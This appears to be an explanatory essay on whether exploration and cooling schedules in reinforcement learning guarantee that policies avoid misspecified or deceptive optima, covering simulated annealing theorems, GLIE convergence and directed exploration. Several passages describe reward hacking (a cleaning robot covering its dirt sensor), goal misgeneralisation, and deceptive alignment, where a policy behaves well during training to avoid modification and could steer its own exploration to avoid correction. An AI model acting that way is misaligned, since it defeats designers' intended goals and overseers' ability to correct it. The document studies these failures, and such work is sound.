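# Whether exploration schedules in training guarantee that learned policies avoid misspecified or deceptive optima

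## What an exploration schedule is, and three ways training can end badly

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical score for its actions. Early in training it tries actions more or less at random, and later it settles on the ones that have scored well. An exploration schedule sets how much the program acts at random or seeks out the unfamiliar at each stage. Mathematicians have proved that certain schedules lead the program past solutions that score better only than similar ones, and on to the one that scores best overall. Whether those proofs amount to a safety guarantee depends on what the score measures and what other behavior could earn a high score.

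### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

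The learner tries to make its discounted return large:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a policy is its expected return, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At least one policy has the highest value in every state, and textbooks call such a policy optimal. It is optimal only with respect to r, which is the only part of the model that represents what anyone wanted.

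Training repeats a loop. The policy picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the learning algorithm uses them to update its estimates of Q, or the policy itself. The updated policy then picks the next action. The learner therefore gets data only about the actions it takes.

A learner has to try actions that look worse because its early estimates may be wrong. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 12 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 6. A learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. In half of all runs, the second action gives 0 on its only trial, so the learner never takes it again and never corrects its estimate. Shimkin's lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* state more generally that a purely greedy learner has a positive probability of repeating an inferior action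 forever, in which case the lost reward grows in proportion to time.

### The schedules in common use

The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it takes one at random. A fixed ε wastes effort for ever, as Murphy notes, so practitioners lower it towards zero. One exact version in Shimkin's notes is

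ε = c / n(s)

where n(s) counts the visits to state s so far and c lies between 0 and 1. Random choices become rarer with each visit. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so they never dry up in a state to which the learner keeps returning.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, already recorded the standard objection to this rule: when it experiments, it is as likely to try a hopeless action as a promising one. Boltzmann choice weights the actions by how good they look:

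π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

When the temperature τ is high, the choice is close to uniform. As τ nears zero, the probability of choosing the action with the highest estimated reward approaches 1. Murphy compares the two rules on a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. In one case the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1, and in the other they are 1 and 9. ε-greedy gives the action with the lower estimate a probability of 0.05 in both cases, while Boltzmann choice gives it 0.45 in the first and almost zero in the second.

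A cooling schedule lowers τ as training goes on. The version in Shimkin's notes amounts to τ = C / log n(s), where C is at least the largest gap between the estimated values of any two actions in that state. With C = 10, the temperature is about 2.2 after a hundred visits and still about 0.7 after a million. It falls this slowly so that the probability of even the worst-looking action falls no faster than 1/n(s), the same pace as the ε-greedy schedule above. Kaelbling and colleagues warned that Boltzmann choice does poorly when the best actions have similar values, and that it can converge needlessly slowly unless someone tunes the temperature very carefully by hand.

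Where training adjusts a policy directly, without going through estimates of Q, the usual device is an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Training maximises expected return plus β times this entropy, and the schedule lowers β. The device is closer to Boltzmann choice than it looks. *Count Counts* (2025), a paper on exploration in language models, shows that for one state, with fixed estimates of how good each action is, the policy that maximises the sum is exactly the Boltzmann policy with β as its temperature. Lowering β is therefore cooling by another route. The reason for lowering it at all, according to the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is that the bonus can pull training away from its original objective: a policy can earn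 part of its score simply by being random.

Other methods steer the learner towards the unfamiliar rather than relying on chance alone. A typical one adds a bonus for actions the learner has seldom tried in a given state, and the bonus shrinks automatically as the learner tries them more often. However, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found that the field relied mostly on ε-greedy, Boltzmann choice and entropy bonuses, partly because they require few assumptions about the task.

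### A cleaning robot with five behaviours

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. A simplified version with invented numbers lets us follow an exploration schedule step by step.

Suppose the robot has five behaviours, each a complete policy for the working day. The behaviours form a row, and training can move the robot only between neighbours. The training reward, or proxy reward, is the score that training maximises, here based on a dirt sensor. The intended reward is the score that would express what the designers want, and it may never be available during training.

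| Behaviour | What the robot does | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | idles at the dock | 4 | 1 |
| B | makes a half-hearted sweep | 2 | 2 |
| C | cleans properly | 7 | 10 |
| D | fiddles with the sensor | 3 | 3 |
| E | covers the dirt sensor | 10 | 0 |

The training reward has peaks at A, C and E. A and C are local optima because no single step from either increases the reward, though a higher peak exists further along. To get from A to C, the robot must pass through B and lose 2 points. To get from C to E, it must pass through D and lose 4. These losses are the barrier depths of A and C. The intended reward has only one peak, at C, so a learner trained on it would reach C from any starting point by comparing neighbours.

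If the robot uses the Boltzmann formula to choose between staying at A and moving to B, it moves with probability 0.45 at temperature 10, 0.12 at temperature 1, and about 3 in 10,000 at temperature 0.25. At the same temperatures, it moves from C to D with probability 0.40, 0.02 and about 1 in 9 million. As the temperature falls, the robot practically stops leaving C well before it practically stops leaving A.

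For simplicity, the randomness here acts on whole behaviours, as it does in simulated annealing, the optimisation method from which cooling schedules come. An ε-greedy learner instead randomises single actions, so many random choices in a row may have to be right before a new behaviour appears.

### Stuck, hacked, or right for the wrong reason

Training can leave the robot idling at A, where every small change lowers its reward and the learning curve goes flat. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call convergence to suboptimal policies a well-known issue in the field. Conti and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it deliberately by adding a trap to a simulated environment, and the method that followed only reward walked into the trap in every run. This is a failure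 of search, the one that exploration schedules exist to prevent.

Training can also take the robot to E. The search has then succeeded, because 10 is the highest possible training score, but the office is filthy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training reward in ways that lower, or fail to raise, the intended one. In this example, C, the behaviour the designers want, is itself a local optimum of the training reward. Getting stuck there is a good outcome, because a robot that explores its way out loses all 10 points of intended reward. Skalse and colleagues observe that better optimisation often changes behaviour unexpectedly, and cite a simulated running creature that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

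The remaining bad ending is goal misgeneralisation, which the survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines as a skill carrying over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. Suppose the designers repair the sensor so that covering it earns no reward. C now has the best training score. Now imagine a variant, C′, that has learned to clear everything off the floor. Everything on the floor of the training office is rubbish, so C′ does exactly what C does and earns the same 7. In another office, where people leave their bags beside their desks, C′ throws the bags away. Even if the designers could have computed the intended reward in the training office, they could not have used it to tell C′ from C, because the two policies act alike there.

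### Two meanings of "deceptive"

The search and safety literatures use "deceptive" to mean different things. In the search literature, it describes a landscape and doesn't imply that a policy is hiding anything. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that pursuing an objective can prevent someone from achieving it, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes their definition of a deceptive objective as one "actively pointing the wrong way". The standard example is a maze in which the score is closeness to the exit. Dead ends near the exit score well, and the search discards routes that first lead away from it, including the one that leads out.

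In the safety literature, "deceptive" describes the policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical system that has its own goal but does what training rewards until training ends, because pursuing that goal earlier would cause training to alter the system. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. Later definitions vary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) requires only that a policy earn high reward mainly for instrumental reasons, that is, as a means to something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires a long-horizon goal, knowledge that the designers do not share it, and deliberate action to disempower people. Under the weaker definition, which is enough for the robot example, a version of C′ would be deceptive if it cleaned to keep training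 from changing its real goal and stopped cleaning when training ended. The C′ that throws away bags would not be deceptive, since it has merely learned the wrong thing.

The two meanings of "deceptive" are independent. A landscape can be full of traps even if every policy in it is honest. A deceptive policy can also arise in a smooth landscape with no traps, and it may have the best possible training score, which a learner caught in a trap does not.

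### What a full guarantee would need

For an exploration schedule to guarantee that the finished policy behaves as intended, four things have to be true together.

1. *The search reaches the best training score.* The robot does not end at A. Convergence theorems, for simulated annealing and for small decision problems, are about this condition.
2. *The best training score marks intended behaviour.* In the table it does not, because it belongs to E. After the repair to the sensor it belongs to C.
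3. *No unintended policy ties with the intended one.* This rules out C′. Training also stops at some point, usually a little short of the maximum, so in practice the condition has to exclude near-ties as well: if training can end anywhere within 0.1 of the best score, no unintended policy may lie within that margin.
4. *Exploration is neither ruinous nor controlled by the policy being trained.*

The last condition concerns what happens during training. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A schedule that tries every action will try that one, and a learner that has destroyed itself or its surroundings does not go on to converge. It also matters whether the policy can influence its own exploration. It cannot influence an ε that falls on a fixed timetable, but in many methods, what the learner tries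 next depends on its progress. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* warns that this creates circular dependencies that can hold exploration back, even when no policy has any goal beyond its reward. If a deceptive policy had this influence, it could avoid the specific trials that would change it.

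## What cooling schedules guarantee in simulated annealing

A full guarantee first needs a search that reaches the best training score. For simulated annealing, mathematicians know exactly which cooling schedules guarantee this. The method imitates a solid cooled slowly enough to freeze in its lowest-energy state. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, trace it to papers by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 1983 and Černý in 1985, which used it to minimise cost functions with many local minima. Cost here is the training reward with its sign reversed.

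### The algorithm

The search moves among a set of candidate solutions, each of which has some neighbours. For the cleaning robot, the solutions are the five behaviours. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a neighbour of the current solution at random.
2. If the neighbour scores at least as well, move to it.
3. If it scores worse by some loss Δ, move to it with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise stay.
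4. Lower the temperature T according to the schedule, and repeat.

Without the third step, the method would be plain hill-climbing, which stops at the first local optimum. Under this rule, the robot accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.82 at temperature 10, whereas the Boltzmann choice between staying and moving gave 0.45. The two rules nearly agree at low temperatures.

If T stayed fixed and the search proposed every move as often as its reverse, it would eventually visit each solution with probability proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 1, the robot would spend about 95% of its time at E and 5% at C. A lower temperature would favour E even more strongly, but Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain that a cold search can take far too long to settle into its long-run proportions. Gradual cooling is an attempt to avoid this delay.

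### Hajek's theorem

How gradual the cooling must be depends on the depth of the traps, that is, on the loss that the search must accept on the easiest way from a local optimum to something better. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, gave a condition on the schedule that is both necessary and sufficient. Iambartsev, in *Simulated Annealing*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the assumptions:

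- There are finitely many solutions.
- A chain of proposals leads from any solution to any other.
- The temperature never rises, and it tends to zero.
- If the search can get from x to y without its score dropping below some level, it can also get from y to x without dropping below that level. Hajek calls this weak reversibility.

Weak reversibility rules out behaviours that the robot can slip into easily but can leave only by passing through much worse ones. The requirement of a route between any two solutions rules out behaviours that it can never leave, such as one that wrecks the robot.

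Under these assumptions, the probability of finding the search at a local optimum of depth d tends to zero if and only if

exp(−d/T₁) + exp(−d/T₂) + exp(−d/T₃) + … = ∞

The probability that the search is at a solution that is not a local optimum always tends to zero. So the probability that it is at one of the best solutions tends to 1 exactly when the sum is infinite for the deepest local optimum that is not a global one, whose depth is d*.

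Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give the intuition. A search in a trap of depth d repeatedly tries to leave, and each attempt succeeds with probability of order exp(−d/T). If these probabilities sum to infinity, successful attempts keep occurring. If the sum is finite, they eventually stop, and a search that is in the trap after the last one stays there forever.

The schedule that theorists usually study is

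T = c / log(1 + t)

where t counts the steps. The probability exp(−d/T) is then (1 + t)^(−d/c). A sum of such powers is infinite when d/c is at most 1. If c is at least d*, the probability of finding the search in any of the traps therefore tends to zero, and if c is smaller, it does not. In the borderline case, c = d*, the terms are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which is the same slow decline that keeps ε-greedy choice from drying up.

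The logarithmic schedule is roughly equivalent to holding the temperature at 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on, staying at 1/k for about exp(kc) steps. At temperature 1/k, the search takes on the order of exp(kd*) steps to settle. The threshold for c is d* because each stage lasts many times longer than the search takes to settle if c is above d*, but only a vanishing fraction of that time if c is below it.

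### The five behaviours under slow cooling

In the robot example, A has depth 2 and C has depth 4, so d* = 4. If c is at least 4, the probability that the robot is at E, with its dirt sensor covered, tends to 1. If c is between 2 and 4, the robot eventually leaves A, but the probability that it is at C does not tend to 0. If c is below 2, the robot can stay at either A or C.

If c = 3, the chance of accepting a move from C to D at step t is at most (1 + t)^(−4/3). These chances add up to about 0.03 over all steps after the millionth, so a robot that is still cleaning properly after a million steps has at most a 3% chance of ever stopping.

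With c = 4 the robot eventually escapes from C, but this can take far longer than the five steps needed to try all five behaviours and compare their scores. At C it proposes D half the time, and at D it moves to E half the time, so its chance of crossing to E at step t is about 1/(4t). If it is at C after 100 steps, the probability that it still hasn't crossed is about 18% by step 100,000 and 1.8% by step one billion. Each tenfold reduction in this probability takes ten thousand times as many steps.

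The temperature itself also falls extremely slowly, as the number of steps needed to reach it shows:

| Temperature | c = 4 | c = 8 | Multiply by 0.99 each step, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,000 | about 9 million | about 300 |
| 0.25 | about 9 million | about 8 × 10¹³ | about 370 |
| 0.1 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6 × 10³⁴ | about 460 |

The theorem concerns the probability that the robot is at E at a given late step, which is weaker than a guarantee that it stays there. To leave E, the robot must lose 7. With c = 8, the chances of leaving at each step add up to infinity, so the robot leaves E infinitely often, though ever more rarely. With c = 4, the sum is finite, and the robot eventually stops leaving.

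### Why practical schedules give up the theorem

The last column of the table shows a geometric schedule, the kind Johnson and colleagues used in a large study of annealing that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review. This schedule reaches low temperatures in hundreds of steps and fails Hajek's condition for every positive depth. A robot at C when the temperature reaches 0.25 has less than one chance in a million of ever leaving.

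Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, report that practitioners consider convergent schedules too slow and usually prefer ones that do not converge. They also describe cases in which theory as well as practice justifies a fixed temperature, or even fast cooling with a small chance of reaching the best solution. Johnson and colleagues got mixed results with geometric cooling. Annealing outperformed the best traditional methods by at most about 5% at splitting a graph into two parts, given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it did better than simple local improvement but consistently worse than the specialised Lin–Kernighan algorithm.

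The theorem is also less reassuring than it sounds, even if running time is unlimited. In practice, users keep the best solution found so far, so the search only needs to visit the optimum once. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that, by this standard, the guarantee for a plain random walk eventually becomes stronger than the one for annealing. The constants in the annealing bounds are often larger than the total number of solutions, and the bounds cannot show that annealing is better than checking every solution in turn. Annealing can still be a good method, but convergence in the limit does not explain its success.

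The designer also has to set c at or above d* without knowing d*. Calculating d* requires knowing where the local optima are and the scores along the paths between them, and a designer who knew that would have little need to search. An upper bound on d* is enough for the theorem, but a cautious bound can greatly increase the number of steps. As the table shows, doubling c roughly squares the number needed to reach a given temperature.

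### Annealing a vector of numbers

Training can change all the numbers inside a neural network slightly at once. The corresponding form of annealing is Langevin dynamics, which follows the slope of the cost downhill and adds random kicks:

x ← x − h∇f(x) + √(2Th) Z

Here x is the list of numbers, f is the cost, h is the step size and Z is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The temperature sets the size of the noise added to the solution's parameters. An entropy bonus instead randomises a policy's actions, so it needs its own analysis.

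Hajek's threshold has a close counterpart here. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated Annealing from Continuum to Discretization*, recount earlier proofs that cooling like c/log t succeeds when c is above the critical depth of the landscape and fails when it is below. Their own contribution is a rate. Let ε now stand for the shortfall from the best score that one is willing to tolerate. The probability of missing by more than ε at time t is at most a constant times t^(−a), where, up to an arbitrarily small amount,

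a = min( ε/c, ½(1 − d*/c) )

Choosing c involves a trade-off between the two terms. If c is barely above d*, the search escapes its deepest trap too slowly, but if c is large, the search stays too hot and keeps jumping away from the optimum. The best compromise is c = d* + 2ε. With a barrier of d* = 4 and a tolerance of ε = 1, that gives c = 6 and a = 1/6, so cutting the bound to a tenth requires running the search a million times as long.

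A computer has to take discrete steps, which adds conditions on their size. Tang, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Discrete-Time Simulated Annealing*, proved the same rate with t replaced by the sum of the step sizes so far. That sum must grow without limit, while each new step multiplied by the sum so far must stay bounded. Steps that shrink like 1/√k meet both conditions, but constant steps violate the second. With 1/√k steps, the first k steps add up to only about 2√k, so a million times as much simulated time requires a trillion times as many updates. Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that the rate cannot be improved, though they did not prove it.

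### Restarts followed by plain descent

Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, put the question the other way round. They ask how much simulated time a method needs to come within ε of the best score with probability at least 1 − δ. With L = log(1/δ), the answer for annealing is roughly

exp(Lc/ε)

where c is the cooling constant and so has to exceed the barrier. For a 5% chance of failure, with c = 6 and ε = 1, this comes to about 6 × 10⁷ units of time. Halving ε squares the figure, to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The formula leaves out constant factors and becomes accurate only as δ shrinks, so these numbers show how the cost grows and are not forecasts.

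Their alternative splits the work in two. Several Langevin searches run independently at one fixed temperature, and the method keeps the best point that any of them has visited. It then turns the noise off and follows the slope downhill from that point. With N searches, the cost is roughly

N exp(Lc/(ηN)) + a term that grows like log(1/ε)

The new quantity η is the attraction margin. Plain descent is sure to reach the best solution from anywhere in a region around it, and every point outside that region scores at least η worse than the best solution.

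The restart method needs less computation than annealing for two reasons. First, annealing has to cool until its own noise is smaller than ε, and escaping from traps becomes very slow as it cools. The restart method only has to land in the right region, and descent then reaches the required accuracy with little computation. Second, only one of the independent searches has to succeed. For an overall failure rate of 5%, each of 24 searches may fail 88% of the time, so all of them can run much hotter and cross barriers faster. If N grows almost in proportion to L, the computation needed for exploration grows only slightly faster than L, whereas annealing's grows exponentially with L.

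Kontoyiannis and Meyn tested this on standard functions of two variables, with a target error below 0.00001 at 95% confidence. On the six-hump camel function, the estimated computation time was 0.05 seconds for restarts and 2.2 seconds for annealing. That comparison favors restarts, because their temperature was the best from a large grid of values, while annealing used a single schedule. Tuning mattered much less on the Griewank function, where restarts met the target with one second of computation over a wide range of temperatures. Annealing, with about 446 seconds, succeeded in 63.5% of 1,000 runs.

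A guarantee for the restart method with a fixed running time requires knowing an upper bound on the barrier, as it does for annealing, and also a lower bound on η. Without those bounds, one can still run the method but cannot say in advance when it is safe to stop.

### High dimension

Both approaches work less well as the number of variables grows. Tang and Zhou's upper bound contains a factor exponential in the dimension. They take this as a sign that annealing becomes exponentially slow, which fits the fact that finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is NP-hard.

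Deep barriers are not the only cause of slow search, as the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular dimples, shows. Its barrier is about 19.3 in every dimension, but it has 63 local minima in one dimension, 3,969 in two and about 10¹⁸ in ten. The least computing time Kontoyiannis and Meyn's restart method needed to meet the target rose from a fraction of a second in two dimensions to about a minute in five and 8.7 hours in ten. Their rule for choosing the temperature was also far off in ten dimensions with 300 searches, where it gave about 23 and the best temperature in practice was about 2.2.

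The share of the space that lies near the optimum shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If independent searches run at a fixed temperature in d dimensions, the gap between the best of n results and the true optimum closes like n^(−2/d). Halving the gap takes twice as many results in two dimensions, 32 times as many in ten, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in a hundred. Matching the temperature to the desired accuracy ε makes the required number of results grow more slowly as ε shrinks, but it introduces a factor that is 120 in ten dimensions and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ in a hundred. These figures count only the number of results, not the computation needed to produce each one.

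Some large problems are still tractable despite these figures. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example of Hajek's made of N identical, independent small problems. There are 3^N solutions, yet at a well-chosen temperature the expected time to find the best one grows only polynomially with N. This is faster than restarting plain descent from random points, because there are so many ways out of a bad solution that the chance of finding one is substantial even when each is unlikely. However, the example has a very convenient structure, and when they wrote their review nobody had extended the result to problems whose parts interact even weakly.

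### What the landscape has to look like

The results for continuous parameters also depend on the shape of the cost function.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The cost rises without limit in every direction (it is coercive) | Tang and Zhou; Kontoyiannis and Meyn | Scores that level off, so that the search can drift away for ever |
| The cost is smooth | Tang and Zhou; Kontoyiannis and Meyn | Jumps and sharp kinks |
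| The slope changes at a limited rate | Tang and colleagues; Kontoyiannis and Meyn | Costs that rise faster than a quadratic far from the centre |
| Barriers are finite | All of them, as a consequence of the other conditions | Walls that no amount of noise can cross |
| The attraction margin is positive | Kontoyiannis and Meyn | Inferior local optima that score arbitrarily close to the best |
| There is one best solution, and no flat ground at the bottom of a valley | Tang and Zhou | Ties, and continuous families of equally good solutions |
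| One barrier is higher than all the others | Tang and Zhou | Two equally deep worst traps |

Some of these conditions are technical conveniences. For example, the six-hump camel function breaks the limit on the slope, and Kontoyiannis and Meyn deal with this by altering the function far from the region of interest. Other conditions are harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every policy has a return between 0 and 100, so the cost cannot rise without limit. Penalising large network weights fixes this, but the theorem then applies to the best penalised score. In many networks, a continuous range of weights also produces exactly the same function, which creates the flat valleys that Tang and Zhou exclude. Hajek's theorem allows ties, but then guarantees only that the probability of being at one of the tied solutions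 tends to 1.

All of these theorems also assume that the search can compute the exact cost, or its exact gradient, at any point. A reinforcement learner can only estimate these by averaging over a limited number of trials, and lowering the temperature does not reduce the error in that estimate.

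## Decaying exploration in small decision problems

When a reinforcement learning problem is small enough to list every state and action in a table, a learner with a suitable exploration schedule provably reaches the best policy, even though it sees only noisy samples of the reward. Unlike Hajek's theorem, the proofs do not involve barrier depth, so the designer can choose a schedule without knowing the landscape. But they assume that the learner can recover from every mistake.

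### Learning a table of values

Q-learning stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The brackets contain a new estimate of what the action is worth, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves towards it. If the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.5 and the entry rises to 2.35.

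The updates balance out, on average, when the table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) explain in an appendix to *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* why this equation has exactly one solution. If we replace each entry in any two tables with the right-hand side of the equation, the rewards are the same for both and cancel when we subtract one table from the other. Taking a maximum or an average cannot widen the largest gap between the tables, and multiplying by γ narrows it. With γ = 0.9, two tables that differ by at most 10 differ by at most 9 after one round and by at most about 0.05 after fifty. There cannot be two different solutions, because replacement would leave both unchanged and the gap between them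 would not narrow.

Value learning in a table therefore has no local optima, while methods that adjust a policy directly can have them. If the cleaning robot learned a table of values for the states and actions in its working day, the 4 points it loses on the way from C to E would not keep it at C. Once it had seen the reward for covering the sensor, the updates would pass that value back to the earlier steps. But Q* is based on the training reward, so a robot that learned Q* perfectly would cover the sensor.

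Each update uses one random sample, so the step sizes have to shrink. For every entry, the sum of the step sizes must be infinite so that the entry can recover from any starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second.

SARSA is a close relative that uses the action a′ the learner actually takes next:

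Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

SARSA's values reflect the exploratory actions it will take later. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem in which going right leads towards a state with one penalized action. Without exploration, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If half of the learner's actions are exploratory, it sometimes takes the penalized action by accident, and going left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. SARSA can therefore reach the optimal values, Q*, only if its exploration fades.

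### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Singh and colleagues gave the name GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", to schedules with two properties:

1. In every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it always takes the action with the highest entry in the table.

They proved that, with probability 1, SARSA's table converges to Q* and its policy converges to an optimal one under any such schedule. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, step sizes that shrink as above, and rewards with finite variance. It also assumes the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called *communicating*. The same schedules work for Q-learning. SARSA's update differs from Q-learning's only when the next action is exploratory, so the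 difference shrinks as exploration decays.

The two schedules from Shimkin's notes, ε = c/n(s) and Boltzmann choice at temperature C(s)/log n(s), come from this paper. Because neither lets the probability of any action fall faster than 1/n(s), these probabilities add up to infinity, which implies that the learner takes each action infinitely often. (The usual version of that implication, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, requires independent trials. Here each choice affects later ones through the table, so the proof uses an extended version.)

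The communicating assumption then implies that the learner visits every state infinitely often. Suppose instead that it kept returning to some states but eventually stopped visiting the rest. In at least one of the states it kept returning to, some action would lead with positive probability to a state it had stopped visiting. The learner would take that action infinitely often and so would keep reaching the abandoned states, which contradicts the supposition.

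Neither schedule contains an unknown threshold like Hajek's d*. Any c between 0 and 1 works, and the learner can calculate C(s), the gap between the highest and lowest entries for state s, from its current table.

Singh and colleagues also studied learners that never stop exploring. If SARSA chooses each action with a fixed probability that depends only on the action's rank, it converges to the best policy that explores in that way. They call this approach somewhat self-contradictory because the step sizes shrink to zero, so the learner eventually explores without learning anything from it.

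### How fast exploration can fade

A choice between two actions shows why the rate of decay matters. Suppose the learner prefers the first action. At step t it makes a random draw with probability εₜ, and half of those draws pick the second action. The probability that no draw ever picks the second action is the product of (1 − εₜ/2) over all steps.

If ε = 1/t², this product converges to about 0.36, so the learner never tries the second action in more than a third of runs. Random draws pick it an average of 0.82 times over an infinite run. If ε = 1/t, the product falls to 18% after 10 steps, 1.8% after 1,000 and 0.06% after a million, and its limit is zero. The limit is also zero if the product starts at any later step, so the learner picks the second action infinitely often.

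The learner needs those repeated trials because a finite number of them can leave it underrating the action forever, as with the earlier action that pays 12 or 0. But exploration is still sparse at the slower rate. With ε = 1/t, the learner picks the second action at random only about seven times in the first million steps.

The schedules depend on the number of visits to a state, n(s), for a related reason. Suppose ε instead shrank as 1/t, where t is the total number of steps, and the learner returned to some state only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The values of 1/t at those visits would add up to 1, so the learner would eventually stop exploring in that state even though it kept returning.

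### Finding the reward in time

A guarantee that the learner will eventually try everything can be useless in practice. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, a wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward comes after 20 right choices. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. When it first succeeds, Q-learning updates only the value of the last choice. It updates the value of the 19th choice when the learner next makes 19 right choices in a row, then the 18th after 18 in a row, and so on. On average, it takes about 2.1 million episodes of random play to update the value of the first choice.

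An ε-greedy learner can be far slower. If its table favours the wrong action at every step and ε = 0.1, it chooses the right action at each step with probability 0.05 and finds the reward about once in 10²⁶ episodes. *Efficient Exploration* gives a similar chain, due to Whitehead, as its main objection to methods that randomise each action separately. A GLIE schedule has to lower ε, which makes finding the reward even less likely.

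Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, worked out when ε-greedy exploration learns efficiently, using a measure called the myopic exploration gap. The gap is large when exploratory actions can easily lead the learner to a better policy. The number of episodes the learner spends on poor policies is at most proportional to 1/gap². If an episode has H steps, each step offers A actions and the only reward is at the end, 1/gap² is 4(A/ε)^H. If there are also small rewards every B steps on the way to the goal, it is at most 4H²(A/ε)^B. With 13 steps, two actions and ε = 0.2, 1/gap² is 4 × 10¹³ without the small rewards and at most about 680,000 with one every three steps. If the small rewards lead away from the goal, the delay is exponential again, because the learner follows them into a corner and stays there.

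Dann and colleagues showed that, even in the worst case, a suitably chosen ε keeps total lost reward over T episodes of H steps from growing faster than about T^((H+1)/(H+2)), so the average loss per episode tends to zero. But for H = 20, halving this bound on the average loss takes about four million times as many episodes. If actions have no effect on the next state, it takes eight times as many.

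### Directed exploration

A learner can do much better by keeping track of what it has not yet tried. In the 20-choice chain, suppose it knows that outcomes are not random and plans as if every untried action led to the highest possible reward. Each failed episode then rules out one of the 20 wrong actions, so the learner succeeds by the 21st episode.

This is the principle behind R-max. When outcomes are random, R-max keeps treating an action as excellent until it has tried it a preset number of times. E3, the algorithm that Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, makes the decision explicit:

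1. In a state that it has not sampled enough, it tries the actions in rotation.
2. In a well-sampled state, it computes the best return it could earn without leaving the well-sampled part of the problem.
3. If that return is close to the optimum, it follows the policy that earns it. Otherwise it heads for an under-sampled state as fast as it can.

E3 thus either earns nearly the best return or is likely to learn something new, and the amount it can learn is limited because there are finitely many states. According to Kearns and Singh, all earlier results for general decision problems were asymptotic and gave no limit on the number of actions required.

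The main bounds are below, most of them as given in *Efficient Exploration*. Here κ is the tolerated shortfall in return, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | How it explores | What the bound limits | Particular assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, an upper-confidence method | Adds √(2 log n / n(a)) to the average reward of each action | Total lost reward, which grows like log n | A single state |
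| E3 | Plans routes to under-sampled states | Actions and computing time, both polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and 1/κ | The basic version needs to know the optimal return; a search removes this |
| R-max | Treats under-sampled actions as the best possible | Poor actions, roughly actions × states² / (κ³(1 − γ)⁴) | A known upper limit on reward |
| MBIE-EB, an upper-confidence method for many states | Adds β/√n(s, a) to the estimated reward | Poor actions, polynomial in the same quantities | A suitable β |
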